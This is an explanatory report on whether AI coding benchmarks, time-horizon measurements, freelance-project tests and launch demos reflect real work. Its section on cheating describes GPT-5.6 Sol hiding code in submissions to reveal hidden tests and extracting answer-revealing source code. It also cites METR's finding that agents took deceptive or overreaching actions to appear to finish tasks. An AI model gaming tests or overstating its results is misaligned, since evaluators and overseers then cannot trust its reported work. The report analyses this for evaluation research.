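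METR's result is about how reliable agents are when they have one attempt, no feedback and a fairly plain harness. Human contributors usually revise their work after review. The calendar agent, whose change the maintainer merged on the second try, would have counted as a failure in METR's test. METR thinks better prompting would likely remove many of the quality problems, so it does not claim that agents are incapable of passing review. It also does not tell people to stop comparing models by benchmark.

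### Why METR found so few unfair tests

METR counted every fix that failed the automated grader as one that maintainers would also reject. Its own check mostly supported this assumption, even though an audit that OpenAI had published two weeks earlier found serious flaws in most of the tasks it covered. The 31 failing patches among the 296 covered 27 issues, and maintainers found a valid patch that the grader had wrongly rejected for only one of those issues.

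The two organisations looked at different problems. OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 kept failing, whereas METR took its 31 patches from its pilot and a later check and did not pick them at random.

Sampling may not explain the whole difference, though. If an agent failed 200 of the 500 tasks, including all 82 that OpenAI found flawed, flawed tasks would account for 41% of its failures, so about 11 of METR's 27 issues should have been affected. A likely reason for the remaining difference is that the reviewers were answering different questions. OpenAI's engineers asked whether a task's tests or description were so flawed that even a capable engineer would struggle to pass. METR's maintainers asked whether they would merge a particular patch. A patch can fail an unfair test and also be poor work, and these maintainers turned down nearly a third of the human fixes too.

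One in 27 is also a very uncertain figure. Even if METR had drawn the issues at random, the 95% confidence interval would extend up to 19%. About 42% of all attempts failed the tests. If maintainers would have accepted 19% of those, the acceptance rate would rise by 8 points, or 12 after the correction, and the gap would shrink from 24 points to about 12.

### Putting the maintainer's judgment into the grader

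If tests leave out what maintainers care about, a benchmark can try to add it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by Cognition, which sells coding agents. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote 150 tasks based on their own projects and listed what they would demand before merging a solution. A solution scores zero if it misses any demand marked as a blocker. Meeting the other demands, such as readability, adds to the score.

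Several of the checks target faults that METR's reviewers complained about. The grader runs the agent's own tests on the old, broken code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there cannot detect the bug. It also checks whether the agent changed unrelated files. A language model reviews style. Another tool adapts the reference tests when a valid solution uses different names, which should prevent failures like the one over `get_annotation`.

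Claude Opus 4.8 was the best model when Cognition launched the benchmark in June 2026. It scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. One task was to make a program print every warning through a new function. For warnings several lines long, Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The output was identical, but a later change to the function would affect only the first line, so the maintainer had made this a blocker.

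Other maintainers might have accepted that, which is a limitation of any grader built on one person's standards. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer misclassifications than on SWE-Bench Pro, but that figure comes from their own analysis of agent runs, not from real merge decisions. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark has since changed to give a zero to runs in which the agent looked up the solution online.

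### Nineteen days without Fable 5

METR's maintainers made hypothetical decisions about old issues. Testing whether a better model changes what developers get done in their own work would require taking the model away from them. The US government did this on June 12, 2026, when an export control directive cut off all access to Claude Fable 5, three days after its release. Access returned on July 1. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, treats the suspension as a natural experiment, a comparison made possible when an outside event changes who has access to a tool.

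Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days. Most of them moved to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro against 80.0% for Fable 5. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, helps with work, it can add a line naming the model, and Hua used this line to tell which one a developer had used. The main outcome was the merge rate, the share of pull requests merged within seven days.

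Hua used difference-in-differences, with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5 as the comparison group, because a simple before-and-after comparison would have included the effects of anything else that changed in June, such as holidays or slower servers. Suppose the Fable 5 users' merge rate had dropped from 93% to 90% when they lost the model, while the other group's dropped from 92% to 91% over the same days. The first group's rate fell by two more points than the second's, so Hua would attribute those two points to losing Fable 5. This is only right if the two groups' rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Hua also adjusted for lasting differences between developers and for whatever affected everybody on a given day.

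With access to Fable 5, the merge rate was 1.4 points higher than during the suspension (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Nobody had Fable 5 in the weeks before its release or during the suspension, so comparing those two periods is a check on the method. The difference should be about zero, and it was −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1). That is compatible with zero but larger in size than Hua's 1.4-point estimate, which gives some idea of the noise.

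Developers also don't always use a model they have access to. Fable 5 appeared in 82% of these developers' pull requests during the first three days, but in 27% after it came back. Adjusting for this, Hua estimates a gain of 2.7 points (−2.6 to +8.0) for pull requests that used Fable 5.

Hua then looked at five ordinary upgrades between April and September 2026, in which the new model scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. Among 1,208 developers who switched, the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2) from the week before to the week after, and the estimate for each of the five upgrades was negative. These developers chose to switch, so this part is not a natural experiment. People who switch early may be better at using new tools, but that should have made the new models look better.

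### How far could the merge rate have risen?

In the week before an upgrade, the developers who were about to switch already got about 95% of their pull requests merged, so no model could have raised their merge rate by more than about five points.

Hua also examined who merged the pull requests. In a sample of 2,019 from the suspension study, 95% were merged by their own authors (it is a coincidence that this figure is also 95%), and 90% had no approval from any other account. The typical pull request was merged within half an hour of being opened. So a merge in this data usually means that the developer decided to keep the agent's work. It doesn't show whether an independent maintainer would have accepted it.

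Only about 8% of the group's pull requests went unmerged while Fable 5 was unavailable, so even a small change in the merge rate could be a large share of the failures. The upper end of the confidence interval is 4.3 points, so the data are compatible with Fable 5 getting about half of those pull requests merged. The upgrades give a tighter limit. The upper end of their interval is 0.2 points, or 4% of the unmerged pull requests. It rises to 0.9 points, or 18%, after subtracting the change among developers who did not switch. Some pull requests also go unmerged for reasons no model can fix, such as the author losing interest.

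Hua anticipated the objection and checked outcomes that had more room to move.

| Outcome | Level before, or typical level | Change after the upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Merged within seven days | 95% | −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2) |
| Merged within one hour | about 75% | 0.0 points (−1.9 to +1.8) |
| At least one failed automated check | 19% | +0.3 points (−1.4 to +2.0) |
| Merged pull requests per week | no upper limit | +2.4% (−4.9% to +10.2%), compared with developers who did not switch |

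The failed checks are probably the best evidence here, because a program, not the author, decides whether a check fails. We might expect a clearly better model to cause fewer failures, but Hua found no drop. The weekly count is much less conclusive, because its interval includes a 10% gain, which most companies would be very glad to have.

These pull requests may also be atypical. Only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests include the model's name in their description, and the suspension estimate uses only about 7% of the 297 developers' pull requests. When Hua repeated the analysis on all of those developers' pull requests, the estimate was +0.5 points (−2.3 to +3.3), although Fable 5 was used for little of that work.

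### Merge rate as a measure

Merge rates are lower in some other collections of pull requests. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that 71% of about 33,600 pull requests by several coding agents had been merged. The rate for GitHub's Copilot was 43%. Documentation changes were merged most often, at 84%, and the rejected pull requests tended to be larger. Rates like these leave plenty of room for improvement, but the agents also had different users, who worked on different projects.

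Comparing raw merge rates can be misleading. Hua pooled all pull requests from seven days in July and August and found that those naming Opus 4.8 were merged 2.6 points more often than those naming Fable 5. A leaderboard based on merge rates would have put the older model first. When he compared pull requests by the same developer in the same project, the difference fell to 0.9 points and could easily have been chance, so the raw difference mostly reflected who was using which model.

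Counting merges can also overstate what agents achieve. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged agent fixes meant to make software run faster. Only 18 delivered the gain, and nine made no significant difference or made things worse. Many of the fixes came with tests, but in 17 of 28 cases those tests also passed on the old code, so they couldn't show that the fix worked.

### Is the benchmark wrong, or was the work easy?

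Hua's title overstates the results. The study found no detectable rise in merges in public projects when developers had a higher-scoring model. It did not measure how long the work took, and a fix that takes five minutes instead of thirty still counts as one merge.

Hua offers two explanations and prefers the first, that developers mostly give agents tasks the older model could already do. He cites an Anthropic survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers. They mainly gave Claude work that was easy to check, and more than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. Developers in his study also don't seem to have moved on to harder tasks after an upgrade, judging by the length of their task descriptions and the share of tasks that were new features. His other explanation is that SWE-Bench Pro doesn't represent real work, because its tests don't cover skills such as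 interpreting a vague request or revising code after a review.

If the benchmark is invalid, an 11-point lead means little for anyone's work. But if the tasks people handed over were easy, the lead may be real and would show up as soon as they handed over harder ones.

Hua's data can't settle which is right, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose SWE-Bench Pro is a perfect measure of success on hard tasks, and a developer opens 100 pull requests. Either model can handle 95 of them, and the other five are as hard as the benchmark. The better model succeeds 11 points more often on those five:

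0.11 × 5 ≈ 0.55 extra merges per 100 pull requests

If benchmark scores had no predictive value, a higher score would imply no extra merges. The suspension estimate has an interval from −1.4 to +4.3, which is far too wide to distinguish a gain of 0.55 from zero. The main upgrade estimate would be evidence against a gain of 0.55, but it no longer is after subtracting the change among developers who did not switch.

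One advantage of the easy-work explanation is that it also accounts for the very high merge rate before the upgrades. But authors who merge nearly every pull request they open would produce the same pattern, however difficult the work. The audits of SWE-Bench Pro and METR's maintainer study show that test scores are inflated, and METR's result for GPT-5 suggests that they can sometimes misorder models. None of this evidence shows that an 11-point lead is meaningless. Testing that would require giving both models the same hard tasks and having people other than the authors judge the results.

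### When researchers choose the tasks

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, avoided two of these problems by setting the tasks himself and measuring how long they took. He randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with one of 13 language models or without AI. The tasks took 26 minutes on average and included revising a report, analysing an experiment and building a project timetable. Each additional year of model progress was associated with an 8% reduction in task time.

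This doesn't contradict Hua, because a model can save someone two minutes on a task they would have finished anyway. But part of the 8% may be the benefit of having any AI at all, rather than a newer one. Merali estimated the trend by placing each model on a timeline by release date and putting the people without AI at month zero. Even if every model saved the same amount of time, the people at month zero would be slower than everyone at later dates, and the line through the data would slope downwards.

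Comparing only AI users avoids this problem. Their tasks took about 6% less time when the model had been trained with ten times as much computing power, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.31). Given the standard error, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 16% less time to 6% more. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) reports a larger effect in the same direction, from an earlier experiment in which 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks. A tenfold increase in computing power made them 12.3% faster.

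The 2025 experiment provides less evidence about agents. On tasks that needed several steps with outside tools, task time fell by 4.8% per year of model progress, which could be due to chance. Merali notes that participants had only a chatbot with limited access to tools, so he may have underestimated what AI could do for such work.

His findings on quality are closer to Hua's. Expert graders marked the analytical and writing tasks on a seven-point scale. When the models worked alone, their marks rose with computing power, and the best exceeded 6. People averaged 3.5 without AI and about 4.35 with it, whichever model they had. Those with weaker models improved on the model's answer, but those with the strongest models handed in worse work than the model produced alone, even though a mark of 5 or more would have doubled their pay.

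## Do longer tasks and paid professional projects make better tests?

Merali's tasks and most of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified typically take a skilled person less than an hour, but plenty of paid work takes days. Some researchers have therefore built tests from longer tasks, and others from projects that clients paid professionals to do. These tests are closer to what most people mean by real work, but they have fewer tasks, and it is harder to tell whether an agent has succeeded.

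### Difficulty in human hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out METR's method for estimating time horizons. METR collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One task, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Another, writing a script that converts data from one format to another with only examples to show the rules, takes 56 minutes, and a third, speeding up a program that simulates trading, takes eight hours. Skilled people made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. For tasks with no successful timed attempt, METR estimates the length.

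The set has since grown to about 230 tasks, and an agent usually attempts each one six to eight times. METR then fits a curve to the results, which METR's Alexander Barry explains in a 2026 note. In a slightly rearranged form, it is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the chance that the agent succeeds on a task that takes people time *t*, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives

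80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/β)

With β = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found it was roughly a fifth, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. The curve is shallow because length is only a rough guide to difficulty. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Such an agent reaches 80% success only on much shorter tasks, because few of those are too hard for it.

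The horizon is not the time an agent can work alone, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A 12-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a manager can hand over any shorter task. METR's Thomas Kwa points out that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes are damaging and hard to spot.

### Off the end of the scale

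In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, and the best models' horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR estimates longer horizons for later models, but with much less certainty.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 5 h to 66 h |
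| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 h | 5 h to 40 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs left out | 71 h | 13 h to 11,400 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | over 270 h | not given |

The Opus 4.5 figure predates the larger task set and a March 2026 correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

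The method needs failures as well as successes. No task is longer than about 30 hours, so if an agent solves most of the longest ones, the data hardly show whether its success rate would drop to half at 40 hours or at 400. A single task can then make a large difference. Joel Becker of METR told the journalist Timothy Lee that adding or removing one task might move the Opus 4.6 estimate to eight or 20 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). When Barry left out the tasks that METR had made public, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because they included a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done very well. Those results may look like contamination, though Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and the model is also good at similar tasks elsewhere.

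Failures on easy tasks also distort the estimate. Barry changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered agent is strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to nine. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Failures on trivial tasks make the curve shallower, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length.

Barry found that fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A critical post, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the 80% horizons are instead about ten times too high. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and on this account the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. Because the two corrections point in opposite directions, the 80% figure is a poor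 basis for a claim about reliability.

Another critic objects in *How to game the METR plot* that only 14 of the original tasks took between one and four hours, the range in which the best models were improving during 2025. Kwa agrees that the shortage of longer tasks is becoming a problem but defends the long-run trend on the grounds that the tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so even large errors in individual lengths would barely change the doubling time. This is a good defence of the trend since 2019, but it is much weaker against doubts about whether progress sped up in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no timed human attempts, as Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out.

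### Cheating on long tasks

All three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol come from one evaluation, which METR published in June 2026 after OpenAI reviewed it, as METR's access agreement required. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies the task forbids. In one task, the agent hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same harness.

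METR's standard rule counts these runs as failures. This may understate the agent's ability, since it could have solved some of the tasks without cheating, as Opus 4.8 apparently could with many of the SWE-Bench Pro bugs it looked up. Counting the runs as successes probably overstates it. Excluding them would also overstate it if the agent cheats mainly when the work is hard, because the remaining runs would be the ones where it was likely to do well. Excluding them also left METR with no data on several long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

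Agents other than GPT-5.6 Sol have also cheated on long tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises its first risk report on AI companies' internal agents, describes cheating in some of the apparently successful runs on such tasks. It also says that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete hard tasks or appear to complete them. So a pass on a long task doesn't establish even that the agent can do it until someone has checked how the agent passed. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, which several people then review.

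### How METR's tasks differ from a job

Kwa's own list of differences begins with context. The people METR times have never seen the code before, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. On a small set of METR's own pull requests, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If that ratio held generally, the 12-hour horizon of Opus 4.6 would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of a maintainer's time:

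12 ÷ 18 ≈ 0.67 hours, and 12 ÷ 5 = 2.4 hours

METR's tasks are also well defined and involve no conversation with people, whereas most projects that last months need several people. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved about as quickly on both. Horizons also vary by field, and METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen.

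A more basic difficulty is that any task a program can grade can also be used for training, and AI companies train their models extensively on such tasks. Kwa thinks it is hard to write an automatically graded task that doesn't overestimate performance in real work, because the task would have to be more realistic than the companies' own training tasks. Benchmarks may also underestimate performance, since their developers mostly choose tasks that current models can't do.

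### Rebuilding a program without its source code

MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI and METR introduced in April 2026, has much longer tasks. An agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original source code. METR's *Progress Report* says that current agents can complete some MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks.

This is strong evidence that agents can do more than small jobs. But rebuilding a program is an unusually convenient kind of long task, because the original already settles what every feature should do. A person designing a new calendar program has to make those decisions without a finished version to compare it with. When there is an original, a tester can easily check the copy by running both on the same inputs and comparing the results. If an agent can make these comparisons itself, it can find and fix mistakes hundreds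 of times without asking anyone.

METR similarly reports that agents complete projects that would take an expert days or weeks when progress is easy to verify, such as rebuilding software, finding security flaws and optimisation. It found them much weaker on challenges that required strategic judgment or predicting what an opponent would do. A success on MirrorCode is therefore stronger evidence about other work with a clear, quick check than about work of the same length without one.

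### Would a client pay for it?

People have to grade much professional work because no program can. In GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, experts compare an AI system's deliverable with a professional's without knowing which is which. In the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, graders judge whether a reasonable client would accept an AI system's work on real freelance projects.

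Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* uses 240 projects, selected from 550 that the researchers collected from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include 3D models, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Each has a written brief, the client's files and the deliverable that a professional produced. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and $633. Three reviewers compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether it meets the brief at least as well. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

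At launch, the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects. Reviewers rejected the rest for amateurish quality, missing pieces, corrupt files and inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 passed 38 of the 240 projects, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 20%, so chance can't explain the rise from the six passed by the best agent at launch. Fable 5 has the highest score on Scale's leaderboard, but it dates from June 2026 and Anthropic has released stronger models since.

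Some of the improvement came from the harness. The launch agents had at most $30 to spend on each project, while the later ones had $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. The later agents also had up to 24 hours on a computer with over 30 professional programs. A second agent reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client might, and the first agent revised it until the reviewer was satisfied or the money ran out. The gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is better evidence of progress in the models, since both had the newer setup.

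Agents' success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as the human time rose, so the low pass rate doesn't mean that agents fail because the projects are long. From this, the Center for AI Safety concluded that time horizons don't fit this work. Current models can't transcribe music, which a professional can do quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. Kwa cites a similar puzzle in SWE-Lancer, another benchmark, where OpenAI found no correlation between a task's price and a model's success rate. METR's horizons may describe software work well but be a poor guide to a mixed set of jobs.

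### The brief and the grader

Both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index use fairly self-contained tasks. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on these benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but argue that even high scores would not imply that agents could do whole digital professions. In one Remote Labor Index project, the agent has to make a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. The brief includes a photograph and a table of specifications, so the agent does not have to work out what the client wants. The Remote Labor Index also excludes projects that require direct contact with clients, such as tutoring, and those whose results take a long time to judge.

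A fixed brief can also count against an agent, because the test allows no revision after the client has seen the work. METR's maintainer study also allowed no revision after review. Fable 5's ring failed partly because its prongs were crudely rounded, and a client might have asked the agent to redo them.

The grading standard matters at least as much. The Remote Labor Index uses one professional's deliverable as the standard, so its score doesn't show how often a second professional would match the first. If a second freelancer would pass 68% of the time, like the human fixes in METR's maintainer study, a fair comparison for Fable 5 would be 15.8 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 23%. Scale reports that its reviewers agreed 94.4% of the time, but such agreement is easy to reach when almost everything fails. Two reviewers who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time:

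0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 0.95

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the reviewers with an AI judge. It set the judge's threshold to match the human pass rate on four earlier models, then applied it to two new ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers passed 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A reviewer has to open the 3D model in the right program to spot this, and agents are still weak at using such software. The judge ranked the AI models almost as people did, so it can help track progress, but it can't show how much of the work a client would accept.

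### FrontierCode and its maker

Cognition, which built FrontierCode around maintainers' standards, has a commercial interest in the results because its coding agent, Devin, competes with those of the companies whose models it ranks. Devin is also one of the harnesses in which the models run. Cognition keeps the tasks private and publishes the scores, which Epoch AI republishes from Cognition's data. Cognition benefits if buyers believe that older tests miss code quality, though it also needs to know which models work best in its own product.

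The tasks are closer to real requests than those of SWE-Bench Pro. Their descriptions are a third as long, and an agent has to infer some of what the maintainer wants. To test the grading, the people who wrote each task tried to pass it with deliberately bad code, then wrote a valid alternative solution to see whether the grader would wrongly reject it. Lu and colleagues also had Devin look for ways to cheat. These checks are sensible, but people working with Cognition carried them out.

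In Anthropic's customer story *Working at the frontier*, Cognition's Silas Alberti recalls that Fable 5 scored about 30% on the hardest tasks, up from around 10% for the previous Opus model. The team first suspected a bug, then found that the model also seemed better in their own work. The story is marketing for both companies, so it adds little evidence beyond the score. It would be much more informative to have independent maintainers judge the same patches without knowing which model wrote them.

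### What realism costs

METR pays the people it times at least $50 an hour, so Lee puts the cost of timing one person on one 160-hour task at $8,000 or more. Few experienced programmers could take a month away from their jobs to do it. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each length. At 160 hours each, a single attempt at every task would cost at least

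300 × $8,000 = $2.4 million,

and some of the attempts would fail. FrontierCode's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, or over 6,000 hours for the 150 tasks. On its 50 hardest tasks, a pass rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

These tests are also expensive to run. Fable 5's budget on the Remote Labor Index allowed up to $36,000 for 240 projects, not counting payment to the human reviewers. Scale says grading by hand makes it difficult to test new agents often. The Decoder reports that Fable 5's first result covered only 218 projects because the June suspension cut off access to the model. Fable 5 scored 16.1% on those projects, and would have scored 14.6% overall if it had failed the other 22.

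These tests are also harder for outsiders to repeat. Cursor could rerun SWE-Bench Pro because it had the tasks and an automatic grader. Only ten of the Remote Labor Index's 240 projects are public, so anyone repeating the main result would need access to the other 230 and a new panel of reviewers.

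## What does a launch demonstration prove?

A launch demonstration, if genuine, shows that an agent can do the task at least once. It reveals very little about how often the agent succeeds, because it shows a single successful run of a single task, both chosen by the company selling the product. By comparison, scoring one agent on the Remote Labor Index takes 240 projects and a panel of reviewers.

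### One good run in thirty

Suppose an agent succeeds on 10% of its attempts at some task, and the attempts are independent. A company that makes 30 attempts will have at least one success to film with probability

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%.

Even with an agent that succeeds 1% of the time, 300 attempts would give the company a 95% chance.

A viewer who doesn't know how many attempts the company made can hardly tell a good agent from a poor one. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time is practically certain to succeed at least once in 30 attempts, but one that succeeds 10% of the time is almost as likely to. If the company had instead announced a single attempt in advance and filmed whatever happened, the better agent would be nine times as likely to succeed.

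Failed attempts are only one of the things a video can leave out. Imagine a two-minute film of an agent fixing the calendar bug. Any of these could be true without the viewer noticing:

- The agent failed 29 times before the run in the film.
- The run took nine hours, and the company cut out the waiting.
- The company went through fifty bug reports to find one that suited the agent.
- An engineer told the agent which file to look in.
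- Someone had already installed the right software and written a test that reproduced the bug.
- The user wanted all-day events to work everywhere, but the company asked the agent only to correct the date in London.

A launch film can show that an agent is able to do a task even if the company discarded other attempts or cut the waiting time. The company can also choose the bug carefully, as long as it only claims that the agent can handle that bug. If people helped the agent or prepared its environment, the film only shows what the agent can do with that support. If the company altered the goal, the film is evidence about a different task.

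### A conversation made from still images

In December 2023, Google released a video in which its Gemini model seemed to watch a person's hands and talk about what it saw. Gemini was answering questions rather than working as an agent, but the example is useful because Google also published many of the prompts, which let people compare the video with what had happened. Google confirmed that it had shown the model still frames from the footage and typed the questions, according to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*. The video's description disclosed only that Google had sped up the responses.

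In one scene, the model follows a ball hidden under one of three moving cups. Chen's Google blog post *How it's Made* (2023) gives the prompt, which numbers the cups' positions, states where the ball starts, works through two swaps as examples and then asks about a third. Chen adds that Gemini sometimes got this wrong, especially when the person swapped two empty cups. In another scene, the person puts down a map and asks for a game idea, and Gemini seems to invent a country-guessing game, though someone had already written the rules and shown it one wrong guess and one right one. Assembly's *Google Faces Backlash for Fabricating AI Interactivity* reports that the researchers edited successful responses together, so viewers didn't see the failures either.

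Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, defended the video as "completely real" because the prompts and responses were real, Fortune (2023) reported. Oriol Vinyals, who co-led Gemini, pointed to the blog post as an explanation of how Google had made the video, according to Android Authority. The blog post was a real disclosure, published at the same time as the video. But Hsiao's defence doesn't address the main complaint, which is that viewers of the map scene heard a different request from the one in the blog post. Inventing a game is more impressive than following the rules of one that someone has explained. Together, the video and blog post support the narrower claim that Gemini could reason about a series of pictures when someone had set up the problem in text.

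### Devin's freelance job

Cognition launched its coding agent, Devin, in March 2024. Wu (2024) wrote in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* that the company had given Devin real jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and that it could do them. A video showed Devin writing and debugging code to run a computer-vision model, then compiling a report. According to LeadDev, Patrick Collison, one of Cognition's backers, wrote at the time that the examples weren't just cherry-picked.

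A programmer with a YouTube channel called Internet of Bugs then compared the video with the original job advertisement. 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* summarises the findings. The client wanted detailed instructions for running the model on a rented Amazon server, and an estimate for the job. Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence of the advertisement, which mentions neither, and told it to figure out the rest. One of the errors Devin fixed was in a file it had written itself. Devin took many hours, while the programmer did what the client had asked for in about 30 minutes. Another engineer noticed the words "road damage" in the search box, which suggests Cognition had looked for a suitable job.

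80 Level concedes that a company can reasonably choose a good example for an advertisement. The altered goal is a more serious problem. Devin got a vision model running, which was not easy for an agent in early 2024, but it did not do the job the client had described.

Wu's launch post also contained better evidence. Devin had resolved 13.86% of the bug reports in a random quarter of SWE-bench, when the best earlier result was 1.96%. That was a very large advance, but Devin still failed on about six of every seven.

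Outsiders could test Devin on their own work once it went on general sale in December 2024. Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) gave it 20 tasks at their company, Answer.AI, and reported the results in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*. Devin succeeded at three tasks and failed at 14, and the other three were inconclusive. Its success rate was 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 36%.

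Devin succeeded at its first two tasks. It copied data from a Notion database into a Google spreadsheet with only a few minutes of human attention, and it built a planet tracker from instructions that a team member sent by phone. Devin would have had a perfect record if the team had stopped there. It completed only one of the other 18 tasks, and the team couldn't find a pattern that predicted which tasks would succeed.

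Some failures also wasted a lot of time. One team member spent several hours trying to get Devin to build a feature, gave up, and wrote it by hand in about 90 minutes. On another task, Devin spent more than a day trying to combine several applications in a way that the hosting service doesn't support.

*Testing Devin* (2024) reports a similar trial at another company, Liquid AI, with one full success and one partial success in ten tasks. Counting only full successes, the two trials together had four successes in 30 tasks, or 13%. An agent with that success rate has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts, so its developer could easily get a good launch video.

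A product with a low success rate can still be useful. *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), by the Liquid AI tester, compares Devin to having three to five interns per engineer and calls $500 a month a good investment. The tester also wrote that Devin still failed when a task became slightly more complex. These trials are now old, and a later marketing page from Anthropic lists Goldman Sachs, Mercedes-Benz and the US Army among Cognition's customers.

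### A browser that "kind of works"

In January 2026, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, announced that a swarm of AI agents had built a web browser. He wrote that the browser "kind of works" and that the agents had run for a week without human intervention. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the post drew more than six million views.

In Cursor's own account, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes hundreds of agents working on a single project at once and writing over a million lines of code. Some agents planned the work and created tasks, and others carried them out. The programmer Simon Willison explains in his notes on the project, also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), that another agent judged at the end of each cycle whether the project was finished.

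Willison also ran the browser himself, and Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), a repost of his notes, describes what he saw. Google's home page looked mostly correct, but its buttons had the wrong style, a huge plus sign floated near one of them, and the tab title was garbled. This agrees well with Truell's description. Willison had recently predicted that somebody would build a browser mostly with AI by 2029, and admitted he might have been off by three years.

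Willison then interviewed Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the project, for *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026). The interview gives Cursor's account of how the agents worked, and running the browser shows what they produced. But an outsider would need the records of the run to check that nobody intervened for a week.

### A compiler that outsiders could test

A compiler translates the code programmers write into instructions a processor can carry out. In February 2026 Anthropic released a compiler, written by its agents, for the C programming language. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that he ran 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents in parallel for two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions, and that the model use cost just under $20,000. The compiler was about 100,000 lines long, could build the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) for three kinds of processor,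 and passed 99% of most compiler test suites.

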